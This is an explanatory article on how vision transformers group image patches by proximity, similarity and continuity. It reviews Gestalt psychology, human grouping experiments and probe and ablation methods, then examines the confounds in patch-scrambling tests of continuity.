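# Continuity, Similarity and Proximity: Testing How Vision Transformers Group Image Regions

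## The three grouping cues and the parts of a vision transformer

Perceptual grouping is how a visual system determines which regions of an image belong together as objects. Psychologists have studied it in people for about a century, and researchers now also study it in vision transformers, neural networks that process an image as a grid of small square patches. Suppose an image shows two blobs side by side on a plain blue background, separated by a narrow strip of blue. The blobs have the same irregular outline, size and shade of red. A vision transformer divides this image into patches, some plain red, some plain blue, and some containing part of the border between the two colors. The input contains no labels showing which blob each red patch belongs to, so the network would need some other basis for sorting the patches into two objects.

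Tartaglini and Lepori (2026), in *I Walk the Line*, used images of this kind to test whether the network groups patches that lie close together (proximity), look alike (similarity), or have edges that join into one smooth line (continuity).

### Proximity, similarity and continuity

All three cues come from Gestalt psychology, an early twentieth-century German school that held that people perceive organised wholes rather than sums of separate sensations. Wertheimer (1923), in *Laws of Organization in Perceptual Forms*, illustrated the cues with patterns of dots and lines, so readers can check them by eye.

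Proximity is the tendency to group elements that are close together. In a row of dots with alternating gaps of 3 and 12 millimetres, people see the closer dots as pairs, and most cannot see the whole row paired across the wider gaps. Similarity is the tendency to group elements that share a visible property. When Wertheimer kept the spacing equal and varied the colour of the dots, people grouped them by colour. People also group elements by shape, size, orientation and texture, and Brooks (2015) remarks in *Traditional and new principles of perceptual grouping* that there may be as many versions of similarity as there are features to vary.

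Continuity, which psychologists also call good continuation, is the tendency to group elements that form a smooth, unbroken curve. People see an X as two crossing strokes, although the same four arms could equally form two V shapes touching at their points. They group each arm with the one opposite, which continues in the same direction. Wertheimer used figures of this type to argue that distance alone could not explain grouping. When one line runs into the side of another, the points of the side line are nearer to each half of the main line than the two halves are to each other, but people still see one whole line with another attached to it.

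Wertheimer left the "good" in good continuation largely to intuition. Later researchers tried to define it more precisely, for instance by asking whether two pieces of edge lie on the same straight line or circle, or whether a smooth curve that bends only one way could connect them. For neighbouring patches, a rough working version is that a line leaving one patch should enter the next at the same place and in about the same direction.

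*A Century of Gestalt Psychology in Visual Perception* (Wagemans, Elder and colleagues, 2012) points out that proximity is formally a kind of similarity in which the shared property is position. This may be little more than a matter of terminology for human vision, but it is close to literally true of a vision transformer, because the network adds a patch's position and its content together in a single list of numbers.

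### Closure and connectedness

Two more cues often occur with continuity. Closure is the tendency to group elements that form a closed figure. If one line joins the two left-hand tips of the X and another joins the two right-hand tips, the X becomes a bow tie, and people tend to see two triangles meeting at a point. The four arms have not changed, so closure overrides continuity here. It does not always do so. Wertheimer gives a figure containing three enclosed areas in which people follow the smooth curve instead.

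Connectedness is the tendency to group elements that touch or that a third element links. Wagemans and colleagues give the example of a paint brush, whose bristles, metal band and handle look different but form one object. Connected elements need not form a smooth line, so a sharp zigzag is connected despite its poor continuity. A dashed circle has good continuity even though its dashes don't touch. Uniform connectedness applies to surfaces, where an unbroken region of even colour or texture counts as one unit.

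The psychologists Stephen Palmer and Irvin Rock objected to treating connectedness as proximity at zero distance, arguing that there must be distinct units before there can be a distance between them. The objection has less force for a vision transformer, because the patch grid supplies the units before any grouping begins.

A filled blob has a smooth, closed outline and a single connected interior, so breaking up the outline risks damaging closure and connectedness along with continuity. An open curve, such as a single wavy stroke, has no closure, and Tartaglini and Lepori ran their main tests on open curves as well as blobs. But a stroke is still one connected piece of colour, so it does not separate continuity from connectedness.

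### Patches, positions and attention

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which applies a network designed for text to square image patches instead of words. Cutting an image of $H$ by $W$ pixels into patches of $P$ by $P$ pixels gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches. A 224 by 224 pixel image with 16-pixel patches therefore gives 196 patches in a 14 by 14 grid. Each colour patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, which a learned linear map turns into a vector for the rest of the network to process.

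The vector so far describes only the contents of the patch, so the network adds a second learned vector, the position embedding, to record where the patch is. Before training, position embeddings contain no information about the two-dimensional layout of the image. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that after training, patches that are closer together tend to have more similar position embeddings, as do patches in the same row or column. The patch vectors therefore carry some information about proximity before the network compares any patches.

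Suppose the two blobs fall on the grid in the same way, so that each patch of the left blob has an identical counterpart in the right one. Li, Salehi and colleagues showed in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) that without position embeddings, the network would give both patches the same vector at every layer. Any account of how a network tells such blobs apart must therefore let it use position. This does not imply that the network groups by proximity, since continuity also requires position to determine whether two edges join.

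The patch vectors then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in the "Base" size that Tartaglini and Lepori studied. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between patches, and a small feed-forward network, which processes each patch separately. Each step adds its output to the vector it received. A patch's vector at a given layer is called its activation. By the middle of the network, an activation can contain a good deal of information about the rest of the image as well as the patch's own pixels.

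Attention heads do the moving. A head is one of several parallel units within a layer, and it follows the recipe that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, devised for translating text. For each patch $i$, the head multiplies the activation by three learned matrices to produce a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It then computes

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j$$

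where $d$ is the length of the queries and keys. In words: the head scores the query of patch $i$ against the key of every patch $j$ by a dot product, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores from growing too large for training to work well. The exponentials turn the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the output $o_i$ is the average of all the values under those weights. With just three patches and scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights come to about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so most of what patch $i$ receives comes from the patch with the highest score. A head "attends" from patch $i$ to patch $j$ to the extent that $a_{ij}$ is large.

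A Base-size network has twelve heads in each of its twelve layers, 144 in all. Each head has its own matrices, so different heads can select patches by different criteria. Some could plausibly select them by proximity or similarity. *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) argues this for vision-language models, which process pictures and text together. The argument is that dot products favour patches with similar vectors, and that some methods of encoding position raise the scores of nearby patches. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured the average distance over which heads attend, and found that some heads in the lowest layers attend close to the querying patch while others already attend across most of the image.

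Continuity requires a more specific relation between patches, which the formula allows. Different matrices produce the queries and the keys, so two patches can have a high score without looking alike. A head could learn to give high weight to a neighbour whose edge begins where the querying patch's edge ends, regardless of what else the two patches have in common. Whether training produces such heads is an empirical question.

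### Object binding, probes and ablations

In cognitive science, object binding means joining features such as colour and shape into one represented object. People with Balint's syndrome, which follows damage to the brain's parietal lobes, can still perceive features when binding fails. For vision transformers, the term has the narrower meaning of representing which parts of an image belong to the same object. Li and colleagues reason that patches are the network's smallest units and that only attention passes information between them. Binding, if it occurs, should therefore appear as a relation between pairs of patches, and the basic question about any pair is whether both belong to the same object.

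*Objects as Addresses* (2026) gives evidence that attention takes part in this. It reports that, inside attention heads, patches of one object tend to read from a common region of the image. In a picture of two buses, patches of one bus can look quite different and still read from the same region. Clustering patches by the query component behind this pattern separated objects of the same category with a score of 0.615, where 1 is perfect agreement with the true objects and 0 is chance. The same method applied to final-layer activations scored 0.289. These results give some indication of where in the network binding happens, but they do not show which cue in the image sends the patches of one bus to a shared region.

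Researchers look for binding with a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations of a network whose weights stay frozen. For a same-object probe, they run many images through the network, collect the activations for pairs of patches, and train the classifier to label each pair "same object" or "different object". Then they test it on images that were not used in training. The score means little without a baseline. Li and colleagues reached 90.2 per cent accuracy on photographs with DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without human labels, but labelling every pair "different object" would have scored 72.6 per cent, since most pairs of patches in a photograph come from different objects.

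A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it, because the probe is itself trained and may pick up a pattern that no later layer uses. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers interfere with the network. In an ablation, they remove one component's contribution, or replace it with something uninformative such as an average, then run the images again and measure the change. If removing a head makes no difference, either the measured result did not depend on that head or other heads compensated.

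Li and colleagues tried an intervention of this sort on DINOv2. They shuffled the same-object part of the activations among the patches of each image and retrained a segmentation component on the result. The component's overlap with the true outlines of individual objects fell from 35.1 to 28.2 per cent. They note that they have not established a causal relationship between binding and performance. Their method assumes that the probe cleanly separates binding from everything else in an activation, and if the separation is imperfect, the shuffle damages other information too.

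If ablating a component lowers a probe's accuracy, this shows that the component helped to build the representation the probe uses. To find out whether the network relies on that representation for its own task, researchers have to measure the network's output after the ablation.

### What each cue predicts

If the network relies on similarity to group patches, it should fail to separate the two identical blobs. A plain red patch in the left blob has the same contents as a plain red patch in the right blob, and looks less like the border patches of its own blob. Grouping by appearance alone would therefore put the red patches of both blobs together. When two objects differ in colour, however, the network should group their patches correctly even if the outlines are broken, because breaking an outline doesn't change the colours.

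Li and colleagues give a small example of the hard case, a picture with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In the middle layers of DINOv2, their probe increasingly identified which individual car a patch belonged to, which similarity alone would not allow. In later layers, it grouped all the red cars together. A single constructed picture illustrates the prediction more than it tests it, but the result suggests that the grouping may differ from layer to layer.

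If a network groups patches by proximity alone, only the distance between them should matter. A patch on the inner edge of the left blob is closer to its neighbour across the blue strip than to the far side of its own blob, so the network would group it with the wrong blob. It would also treat any two pairs of patches separated by the same distance alike, whatever the patches contained and whether or not an outline ran between them.

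Rotating every patch of a blob in place would test continuity separately from similarity and proximity. Each patch keeps its pixels and position, so the colours and distances stay the same, but the pieces of the outline no longer meet. Grouping should get worse if it rests on continuity and stay the same if it rests only on colour and distance. Because the rotation may also disrupt closure and connectedness, a decline would show that grouping depends on how edges meet, but further controls would be needed to show that it depends on smooth joining in particular.

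Each of these predictions treats one cue as the sole explanation, which would be surprising. Brooks stresses that Gestalt cues hold only when other things are equal. In most images they are not, because the cues reinforce one another or compete. Wertheimer had already noticed that when proximity dominates a pattern, gradually widening the gaps eventually makes similarity determine the grouping.

Research on networks also suggests a mixture. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that a probe becomes steadily less likely to link two patches of the same object as the distance between them grows, until the rate levels off above zero. The signal also separates objects of different classes more reliably than objects of the same class, which distance alone would not explain. Arnold and Gröbner (2026), in *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in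 Vision Transformers*, describe the earlier evidence for proximity in vision models as mixed, and cite models' ability to recognise dashed curves as a sign of continuity.

Tartaglini and Lepori therefore ask how much continuity adds beyond similarity and proximity. The answer is how much grouping declines when the outline breaks, and how much of it remains.

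## How experiments on people measure each cue separately

Wertheimer's figures show that each cue affects grouping, but not how strongly. If the dots in a grid are closer together along the columns but match in colour along the rows, proximity and similarity conflict, and his account doesn't predict which will prevail. Kubovy, Holcombe and Wagemans (1998), in *On the Lawfulness of Grouping by Proximity*, cite Julian Hochberg's opinion that the Gestalt programme failed for this reason. Later experimenters measured the cues by following three rules, which also apply to tests on networks. They varied one cue by degrees instead of switching it on and off, held the other cues fixed, and put different cues on a common scale to measure how much of one offsets another.

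### Dot lattices and the distance law

A dot lattice is a regular grid of identical dots in which people can see parallel strips running in several directions. Kubovy and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which seven people saw lattices of yellow dots on a blue disc, each for 300 milliseconds. After each lattice, the observer saw four circles, each with a line through it at a different angle, and picked the line that matched the direction of the strips. The experimenters used sixteen lattices with different spacings and angles, and rotated each one randomly so that a habit such as seeing vertical columns would not favour any particular spacing.

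They kept the exposure short to avoid a problem with an earlier method. In that method, people watched a lattice for two minutes and pressed keys to show which grouping they saw, and these instructions suggested that the grouping should change. In related work on reversible figures, observers who knew that a figure could reverse saw about twenty times as many reversals as those who did not.

Every strip that a person could see was a straight row of identical dots. Similarity and continuity therefore favoured no direction over another, which left distance as the main difference between them. Let $a$ be the shortest distance between dots in a lattice and $v$ the distance along some other direction. Kubovy and colleagues found that

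$$\frac{p(v)}{p(a)} = e^{-\alpha\,(v/a - 1)}$$

where $p(v)$ is the probability of seeing strips along the direction with spacing $v$, and $\alpha$ measures how sensitive a given person is to proximity. A typical value of $\alpha$ was 6.6.

Suppose a rectangular lattice has dots 10 millimetres apart along the rows and 12 millimetres apart along the columns, so that $v/a = 1.2$. The odds of columns against rows are $e^{-6.6 \times 0.2}$, or about 0.27, so people should see columns about 27 times for every 100 times they see rows. Dots along each diagonal are about 15.6 millimetres apart, and the odds of each diagonal against rows are 0.024. Since the four probabilities sum to one, people should see rows on about 76 per cent of trials, columns on 20 per cent, and each diagonal on just under 2 per cent. If the column spacing grows to 15 millimetres, the odds of columns against rows fall to about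 0.04.

After a correction for people picking the wrong line on the response screen, the law accounted for at least 92 per cent of the variation in how often each observer chose the shortest direction. The angle between the strips explained very little of the remaining variation. The exact form of the curve is less certain, because a power function fits almost perfectly over the same distances and the data are not enough to distinguish the two.

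The law depends only on the ratio of distances. Kubovy and colleagues checked this by showing ten students the same five lattices at three densities, and density made no detectable difference. People therefore mostly group across a gap of 12 millimetres when the alternative is 15 millimetres, but mostly do not when the alternative is 10. If a test of proximity in a network recorded only the distance between two patches, it would leave out the distances to competing patches, which matter just as much in people.

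Another experiment used lattices in which the gaps along one direction alternated between short and long, like Wertheimer's row of paired dots. The odds of seeing strips along that direction depended on the longer gap, not the average. People apparently grouped the close dots into pairs first, and the distance between pairs then affected grouping according to the same law as the distance between single dots.

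Experimenters still use the method. *An efficient Bayesian observer model of attractive and repulsive temporal context effects* examines how seeing one lattice affects a person's perception of the next. Tests on a frozen vision transformer avoid this effect because the network carries nothing over from one image to another.

### Trading proximity against similarity

Once distance has a scale, experimenters can measure other cues in units of distance. The first to try this did not scale distance beforehand. In 1937 the psychologist Rush changed the spacing of dots until proximity and similarity balanced, and concluded that similarity "equals about 1.5 cm of Proximity". Wagemans and colleagues explain that this method does not work because a balance point shows only where two cues are equally strong. It does not show how much the odds change when one cue becomes stronger, so it cannot show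 how the cues combine.

Kubovy and van den Berg (2008), in *The whole is equal to the sum of its parts*, varied proximity and similarity together in rectangular lattices of dots that differed in contrast against the background. In some lattices, dots of equal contrast lay along the shorter spacing, so both cues favoured the same strips. In others, they lay along the longer spacing, so the cues conflicted. The experimenters varied the ratio of the two spacings and the size of the contrast difference, and observers reported the direction of the strips as before.

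The analysis used log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. On this scale the distance law becomes a straight line with slope $-\alpha$. Changing the contrast difference moved the line up or down without changing its slope, so the effects of distance and contrast difference add.

Suppose a certain contrast difference adds 0.66 to the log-odds of columns. In the lattice with spacings of 10 and 12 millimetres, the odds of columns rise from 0.27 to about 0.52. Moving the dots in each column from 12 to 11 millimetres apart would have the same effect. If the cues are additive, this contrast difference is equivalent in every lattice to changing a distance by a tenth of the shortest spacing.

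Van der Hulst, van Heusden and colleagues (2023), in *Additivity of grouping by proximity and luminance similarity*, repeated the experiment and again found that the effects added, both on average and for individuals. Every observer grouped by proximity, but some showed no grouping by similarity in brightness. When the researchers increased the brightness differences to make the two cues closer in strength, the effects no longer simply added, and the effect of one cue depended on the level of the other. They concluded that additivity depends on the cues' relative strength and is not a general rule of grouping. A weak cue may look additive partly because any interaction with it would be small and hard to detect. If the same holds for networks, a measurement of what continuity adds to similarity may apply only to images whose cues are about as strong as those tested.

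Other patterns also let experimenters trade one cue against another. Lin and Chen (2017), in *Examining the Relative Strength of Proximity and Similarity Laws*, scattered sets of three dots over a display. Observers saw a clockwise spiral if they grouped the central dot of each set with one of its companions, and an anticlockwise spiral if they grouped it with the other. Where the trade-off was greatest, cancelling the advantage of the nearer dot took a contrast difference of about 6 decibels, roughly a doubling of contrast.

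Johansson and Ulrich (2024), in *Serial processing of proximity groups and similarity groups*, measured reaction times and found evidence that people process proximity groups before similarity groups. The results above don't show that the visual system processes the two cues at the same time, since how cues combine in the final judgement is a separate question from when each one takes effect. The question of timing roughly corresponds to asking at which layer of a network a cue matters.

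### Continuity and the Gabor-path task

Ordinary dot lattices cannot measure continuity, because all the possible strips are equally straight and the dots have no orientation. In 1993 David Field, Anthony Hayes and Robert Hess instead used Gabor patches, which have an orientation because each is a small set of blurred stripes that fades out at the edges. The display contains many patches at random orientations and a few that line up along an invisible path. The observer has to find the path, a task researchers nicknamed "snake in the grass".

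People find the path easily even when its direction turns by 30 degrees from each element to the next. If the elements on the path have random orientations, the path disappears, although their positions haven't changed. Curved paths are important because one long, straight detector could pick out a straight path without linking any elements.

The task can also separate continuity from similarity. In a straight path, the elements can share an orientation whether they point along the path, lie across it like the rungs of a ladder, or slant across it. People readily detect paths whose elements point along them, need more effort for ladders, and do little better than chance with slanted elements, as Reuther, Chakravarthi and Martinovic (2025) recount in *Contour integration in the parafovea and the near periphery*. Because the elements are equally similar in all three cases, similarity alone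 cannot explain these differences.

Field, Hayes and Hess explained their results with an association field, a region around each element within which others can link to it. In *Integration of contours*, Hess and Field describe it as a set of rules, taken from good continuation, for which alignments let elements join. Two elements link strongly if a smooth curve could pass through both and each is aligned with that curve. The link weakens as the elements get farther apart or the curve bends more sharply.

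These measurements depend on spacing, because people could find a path by proximity alone if its elements were closer together than those in the background. In *Effects of Spatial Frequency Similarity and Dissimilarity on Contour Integration*, Persike and Meinhardt (2015) matched the whole distribution of distances between neighbouring elements, not just the average. They measured these distances in 25,000 generated background patterns and spaced the path elements to match. Each display without a visible path also contained a hidden one, built in the same way but with its elements at random orientations. The same reasoning applies to rotating the patches of a blob in place.

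Even so, the displays contained an unintended cue. In some trials, the path elements had random orientations but stripes of equal width, while stripe width varied among the background elements, so that only similarity could reveal the path. In early testing, many people picked the right display more often than chance but could not report the path's shape. They had noticed an unusual number of medium-width stripes in one area. Persike and Meinhardt removed this cue by giving the comparison displays the same number of medium-width elements. People could then scarcely see paths marked only by equal stripe width, but they still found aligned paths fairly easily, even when stripe width varied up to eightfold along them. A probe's accuracy could also depend on an unintended cue, so it needs the same scrutiny.

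Continuity and proximity are not always independent. Alignment and distance had additive effects when experimenters replaced the dots of a lattice with Gabor patches, according to Wagemans and colleagues, but the relation is different away from the centre of vision. Reuther and colleagues showed twelve observers paths of seven elements at 7, 10.5 and 15.75 degrees of visual angle from where they were looking. They varied the spacing of the elements and how much the path zigzagged, and measured the lowest contrast at which observers could tell which side the path was on.

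At 7 degrees, people needed a contrast of only about 17 or 18 per cent, and spacing made little difference except for a small advantage for the closest elements. Further out, the required contrast rose steeply with spacing. At 15.75 degrees, many observers could not find widely spaced paths even at the screen's maximum contrast. Reuther and colleagues infer that there are two mechanisms, and that the efficient linking of an association field happens only in central vision. Even their results at 7 degrees don't fit the original model neatly, because it assumed that links weaken with distance.

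A standard vision transformer has no direct counterpart to this difference between central and peripheral vision, because its patches are all the same size. The results are still a reason to test continuity at more than one spacing, because an effect between neighbouring patches may not extend across a gap.

### Breaking alignment by degrees

Finding a path is very different from recognising an object, so Pelli, Majaj and colleagues (2009), in *Grouping in object recognition*, built ten letters out of Gabor patches and asked people to identify them against visual noise. They disrupted the strokes by rotating the patches, moving them sideways off the stroke, or swapping their light and dark stripes. The changes alternated in direction from patch to patch, so each stroke appeared to zigzag.

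To compare these disruptions, Pelli and colleagues fitted a wave to the zigzag and measured the angle at which the wave crossed its central axis. They called this angle "wiggle". A smooth stroke has a wiggle of 0 degrees, and larger angles mean poorer continuation.

They then measured each person's threshold, the contrast needed to identify 82 per cent of the letters, and compared it with that of an ideal observer, a program that makes the best possible use of the image. Efficiency is the ideal observer's threshold energy divided by the person's, where energy is proportional to contrast squared. Wiggle had practically no effect on the ideal observer, so rotating the patches left the letters about as easy to tell apart in principle, and the added difficulty lay in human vision.

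Efficiency was about 8 per cent for smooth letters and stayed near that level up to a wiggle of 15 degrees. Beyond that, it fell in inverse proportion to the wiggle, to about 3.7 per cent at 30 degrees and 1.9 per cent at 60 on the fitted curve. All three kinds of disruption fell on the same curve, which is good evidence that they lowered efficiency by reducing continuity and not through a side effect specific to rotation or displacement.

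Only two people took part, one of them an author, though each completed thousands of trials. Both had at least 2,000 practice trials with every set of letters, so unfamiliarity with the shapes probably doesn't explain the results. Pelli and colleagues also suggest that wiggle might make a letter more complex by adding features that a person has to detect. They consider this compatible with grouping, since several smoothly aligned patches would count as one feature. When they reanalysed the 1993 path-detection results, they found nearly the same inverse relation between wiggle and performance.

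Comparing only smooth letters with letters at 60 degrees would have shown a large drop in performance but missed the tolerance for small misalignments. Rotating a network's patches by quarter turns is a similarly coarse test, but moving a patch a few pixels at a time can show how precisely the edges have to meet.

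## Building images that separate the cues

In a photograph, the patches of an object usually lie together, share colours and have edges that join, so all three cues favour the same grouping. Tartaglini and Lepori generated simple shapes by computer and broke up their outlines, keeping the colours and the occupied area the same. If breaking an outline also changes something else, their results may not be due to continuity alone.

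### Blobs and curves

To make a blob, the program picks a centre far enough from the image border for the whole shape to fit. It places points around the centre at slightly irregular angles and random distances, joins them with a smooth closed curve, and fills the curve with a single colour. Separate settings control the blob's size and the complexity of its outline. The blob and the background take different colours from a list of eleven (red, blue, green, yellow, purple, orange, brown, pink, grey, black and white).

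To make an open curve, the program starts at a point well inside the image and adds points one at a time, limiting the length of each step and the sharpness of each turn. It tries again if a point would leave the permitted area, fall too close to earlier points or make the path cross itself. It then fits a smooth curve through the points and draws it as a stroke 6 pixels thick, using the same list of colours.

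Each image for the same-object test contains two identical copies of one blob or curve, so that similarity alone cannot tell the objects apart. But the copies may not match patch for patch. Unless the distance between them is a whole number of patches, the grid cuts their outlines in different places, and corresponding border patches differ. When Li and colleagues compared four identical pictures of a car, they avoided this by aligning the patch grid the same way on each picture. Tartaglini and Lepori do not mention doing this.

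The copies lie between 5 and 12 pixels apart. If they were on opposite sides of the image, a probe could label nearby patches "same object" and distant ones "different object" without using the outlines, and would do just as well on scrambled images. Tartaglini and Lepori kept the gap small so that proximity alone could not fully solve the task.

Proximity still helps a good deal. If two blobs each fill a square of 4 by 4 patches and sit side by side, they contain 496 pairs of patches, 240 within a blob and 256 between blobs. A rule that labels a pair "same object" if the patch centres are at most 3.2 patch widths apart is right for 402 pairs, or 81 per cent. With four empty columns between the squares, a rule with a longer cutoff would be right every time. Real blobs are rounder and may lie diagonally, so the figure would vary, but chance is clearly too low a standard for judging how well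 a probe groups scrambled patches.

The small gap is also a problem because it is narrower than any patch size Tartaglini and Lepori used (14, 16 or 32 pixels). If the whole gap falls inside one patch, that patch contains part of both objects, and it isn't clear which object it belongs to. If the objects have straight facing edges 8 pixels apart and are placed at random on the patch grid, this happens half the time with 16-pixel patches and three-quarters of the time with 32-pixel patches. They do not explain how they label such patches.

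### The two scrambles

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had already rearranged images along a transformer's patch grid. In *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation*, they cut photographs into square tiles and either shuffled the tiles or rotated each one at random. Vision transformers still recognised many images that people could not. A network trained only on shuffled images scored 79.1 per cent on ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, about 5 points below a network trained normally. A vision transformer can therefore classify images well while making little use of how the pieces fit together, so scrambling would not necessarily affect grouping.

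Tartaglini and Lepori scrambled only the patches that contain part of an object. For the orientation scramble, they rotated each of these patches in place by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, chosen at random. Qin and colleagues also allowed 0 degrees, so about a quarter of their tiles stayed unrotated.

The location scramble shuffles all of an object's patches among the positions the object already occupied, without rotating them. Qin and colleagues point out that shuffling patches is equivalent to shuffling their position embeddings. The network therefore receives the same patches as in the intact image, but with some of the positions attached to the wrong patches. The orientation scramble has no such equivalent, because it rearranges the pixels inside a patch, which changes the vector the network computes from them.

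Both scrambles have to follow the model's patch grid. Suppose an experimenter cut an image into 16-pixel tiles for a model with 14-pixel patches. The second patch would cover pixels 15 to 28 and contain the end of one tile and the beginning of the next, with a false edge between them. The scramble would then change what was inside the patches as well as how they fitted together.

Qin and colleagues avoided this by making the tile size a whole multiple of the patch size. This works for shuffling tiles, but not for rotating patches in place. A quarter turn of a 32-pixel tile moves each of its four 16-pixel patches to a different corner and leaves them joined to one another as before. Rotating patches without moving them requires tiles of exactly one patch, so Tartaglini and Lepori made separate scrambled images for patch sizes of 14, 16 and 32 pixels.

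### Two patches followed through the scrambles

In an example image, a red blob on a blue background covers a square of 4 by 4 patches, each 16 pixels wide. The outline passes through the twelve outer patches, and the four inner patches are plain red. Patch A is the second patch in the top row. Its upper half is blue and its lower half is red, so a horizontal edge crosses it 8 pixels from the top and joins the edges in the patches on either side. Patch B, directly below A, is plain red.

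In the orientation scramble, a quarter turn clockwise makes the left half of A red and the right half blue. The edge inside A now runs vertically and no longer meets the edges on either side. If the surrounding patches stayed the same, the turn would also create an 8-pixel false edge on each of A's four sides, where red would touch blue.

After a half turn, A is red above and blue below. The edge is still horizontal and meets its neighbours at the right height, but the colours are reversed. Red now touches blue along the full length of all four sides, so there are 64 pixels of false edge instead of 32. B is unchanged in both cases, because a plain square looks the same after any turn.

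In the location scramble, A and B might swap places. B then forms a square red bump on the outline in the top row, and A's blue half makes a rectangular hole inside the blob. Both patches keep their pixels and orientation. In a full shuffle, a plain patch has a 1 in 4 chance of landing in one of the four inner positions, where it would look just like the patch it replaced.

### What each scramble keeps and destroys

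| Property | Orientation scramble | Location scramble |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | Kept | Kept |
| Patch content | Same pixels, turned; plain patches unchanged | Kept exactly |
| Position | Kept for every patch | Kept for the object as a whole; changed for most patches |
| Edge alignment | Mostly destroyed | Mostly destroyed |
| Closure | Destroyed in blobs; absent from curves | Destroyed in blobs; absent from curves |
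| Connectedness | Weakened in blobs, whose plain interior stays joined; mostly destroyed in curves | Weakened in blobs, with holes inside; mostly destroyed in curves |
| Global shape | Kept roughly, to within a patch | Occupied area kept; parts rearranged |

Colour is the only property that both scrambles preserve. The location scramble moves patches without changing their contents, and the orientation scramble turns them in place. If grouping gets worse under both, neither moving nor turning the patches can be the whole explanation. This is a good reason to use both scrambles, but it does not separate continuity from the other properties that both damage.

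Closure and connectedness are the obvious other cues that could explain worse performance on the scrambled blobs. A network that grouped patches by following unbroken colour, whether or not edges joined smoothly, would also perform worse on them.

The scrambles also add new edges. In the example, rotating A put a border between red and blue on each of its sides, and a network could reasonably treat such a border as evidence that an object ends there. These false edges might then worsen grouping even if the network had never used the original outline.

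The scrambles also change how similar neighbouring patches are, even though the colours stay constant. Neighbouring patches on a smooth outline usually contain edges with similar orientations. The orientation scramble reduces this similarity because a quarter turn makes a horizontal edge vertical. The location scramble leaves every edge at its original angle but gives it different neighbours. A network that grouped nearby patches with similarly oriented edges would therefore do worse on both scrambles, even if it ignored whether the edges met.

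Plain interior patches can make the effect of the orientation scramble look smaller. The input for patch B is the same before and after the scramble, so B's activation can change only through attention to other patches. Pairs of interior patches are therefore useful, because any change in how the network groups them must come from their surroundings. But these pairs may also remain easy to group, and averaging them with the other pairs would then hide a large effect on the border patches. Separate results for interior and border pairs would show whether this happens.

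The share of interior patches also depends on the patch size. A blob that fills a 96-pixel square covers 36 patches of 16 pixels, and 16 of those are interior. With 32-pixel patches, it covers nine, and one is interior. The orientation scramble therefore alters 56 per cent of the object's patches in one model and 89 per cent in the other. This makes it hard to compare how much models with different patch sizes rely on continuity.

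The curves remove some of these confounds. They have no closure to lose, and their 6-pixel strokes are too thin to fill a patch, so there are no plain interior patches. If scrambling affects curves as well as blobs, closure and filled interiors cannot fully explain the effect.

The other confounds remain, including the loss of connectedness. Rotation also makes neighbours less similar in orientation and creates many new line ends, where the stroke stops abruptly at the side of a patch. With curves, if a straight section of stroke passes through the centre of a patch, a half turn leaves the patch unchanged, so about one in three rotations of such a patch has no effect. Tartaglini and Lepori later tested attention heads on images that used only quarter turns, which avoids this problem.

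### How a global task can have a local solution

*Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) shows how easily test images can contain a cue that their designers did not intend. Funke, Borowski and colleagues tested whether networks could tell closed contours from open ones. They expected this to be difficult, because judging closure seems to require following a line all the way round, and networks were thought to rely mainly on local detail.

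Each image contained one main contour made of three to nine straight segments. The contour was closed in half the images and had a gap of 20 to 50 pixels in the other half. Between 10 and 25 distractors, each made of one or two line segments, surrounded it. Funke and colleagues generated the images in pairs with the same distractors and almost the same main contour, to prevent the network from using differences other than closure.

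ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, reached 99.95 per cent accuracy after being trained on the task. People who saw two images for a tenth of a second each picked the one with the closed contour 88 per cent of the time. The network's high accuracy alone does not show that it had learned what a closed contour is.

Funke and colleagues checked this with BagNet-33, a related network that examines an image only in pieces of 33 by 33 pixels and so cannot follow a contour around it. It still scored close to 90 per cent. Maps of which pieces influenced its answers showed that it used line ends on short segments. The distractors' segments were all about as long as one piece or longer, while the main contour's could be shorter, so a line end on a short segment had to belong to the main contour and meant that it was open.

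ResNet-50 did not necessarily use the shortcut. In images made to test this, the distractors had one short segment and one long one, so a line end on a short segment no longer identified the main contour. BagNet-33 failed on these images but ResNet-50 still did well, so ResNet-50 was probably not relying heavily on this cue.

But ResNet-50 didn't seem to recognise closure in general either. Funke and colleagues tested it without retraining on 15 variants of the images. It still worked on curved contours up to a certain size and on contours with more segments, but its accuracy fell almost to chance when the lines changed colour or thickness. They adjusted the decision threshold for each variant, so these failures did not simply come from using a threshold suited to the original images.

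The same checks would work for the blobs and curves. A counterpart to BagNet-33 would be a probe that receives only the contents and positions of two patches, before any attention step has brought in information from the rest of the image. Its accuracy would show how well the task can be done without seeing the outline beyond those two patches. Li and colleagues tested an even simpler baseline on photographs. A single threshold on the distance between two patch embeddings gave 77.16 per cent accuracy, less than 5 points above the score for always answering "different object". A threshold on distance across the patch grid would show how accurate proximity alone could be on the blobs and curves.

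### Further controls

No single change to the images would remove every confound, but several would each remove one or two. Researchers have already used some of these changes with other networks or with people, but applying them to a same-object test on vision transformers is still a proposal.

The simplest improvement would be to shift each copy by a whole number of patches. With 16-pixel patches, for example, a blob 88 pixels wide could have its copy 96 pixels, or six patches, to the right. This would leave a gap of 8 pixels, within the range that Tartaglini and Lepori used. If a grid line runs through the gap, no patch contains both objects, and each patch of one blob has an exact counterpart in the other.

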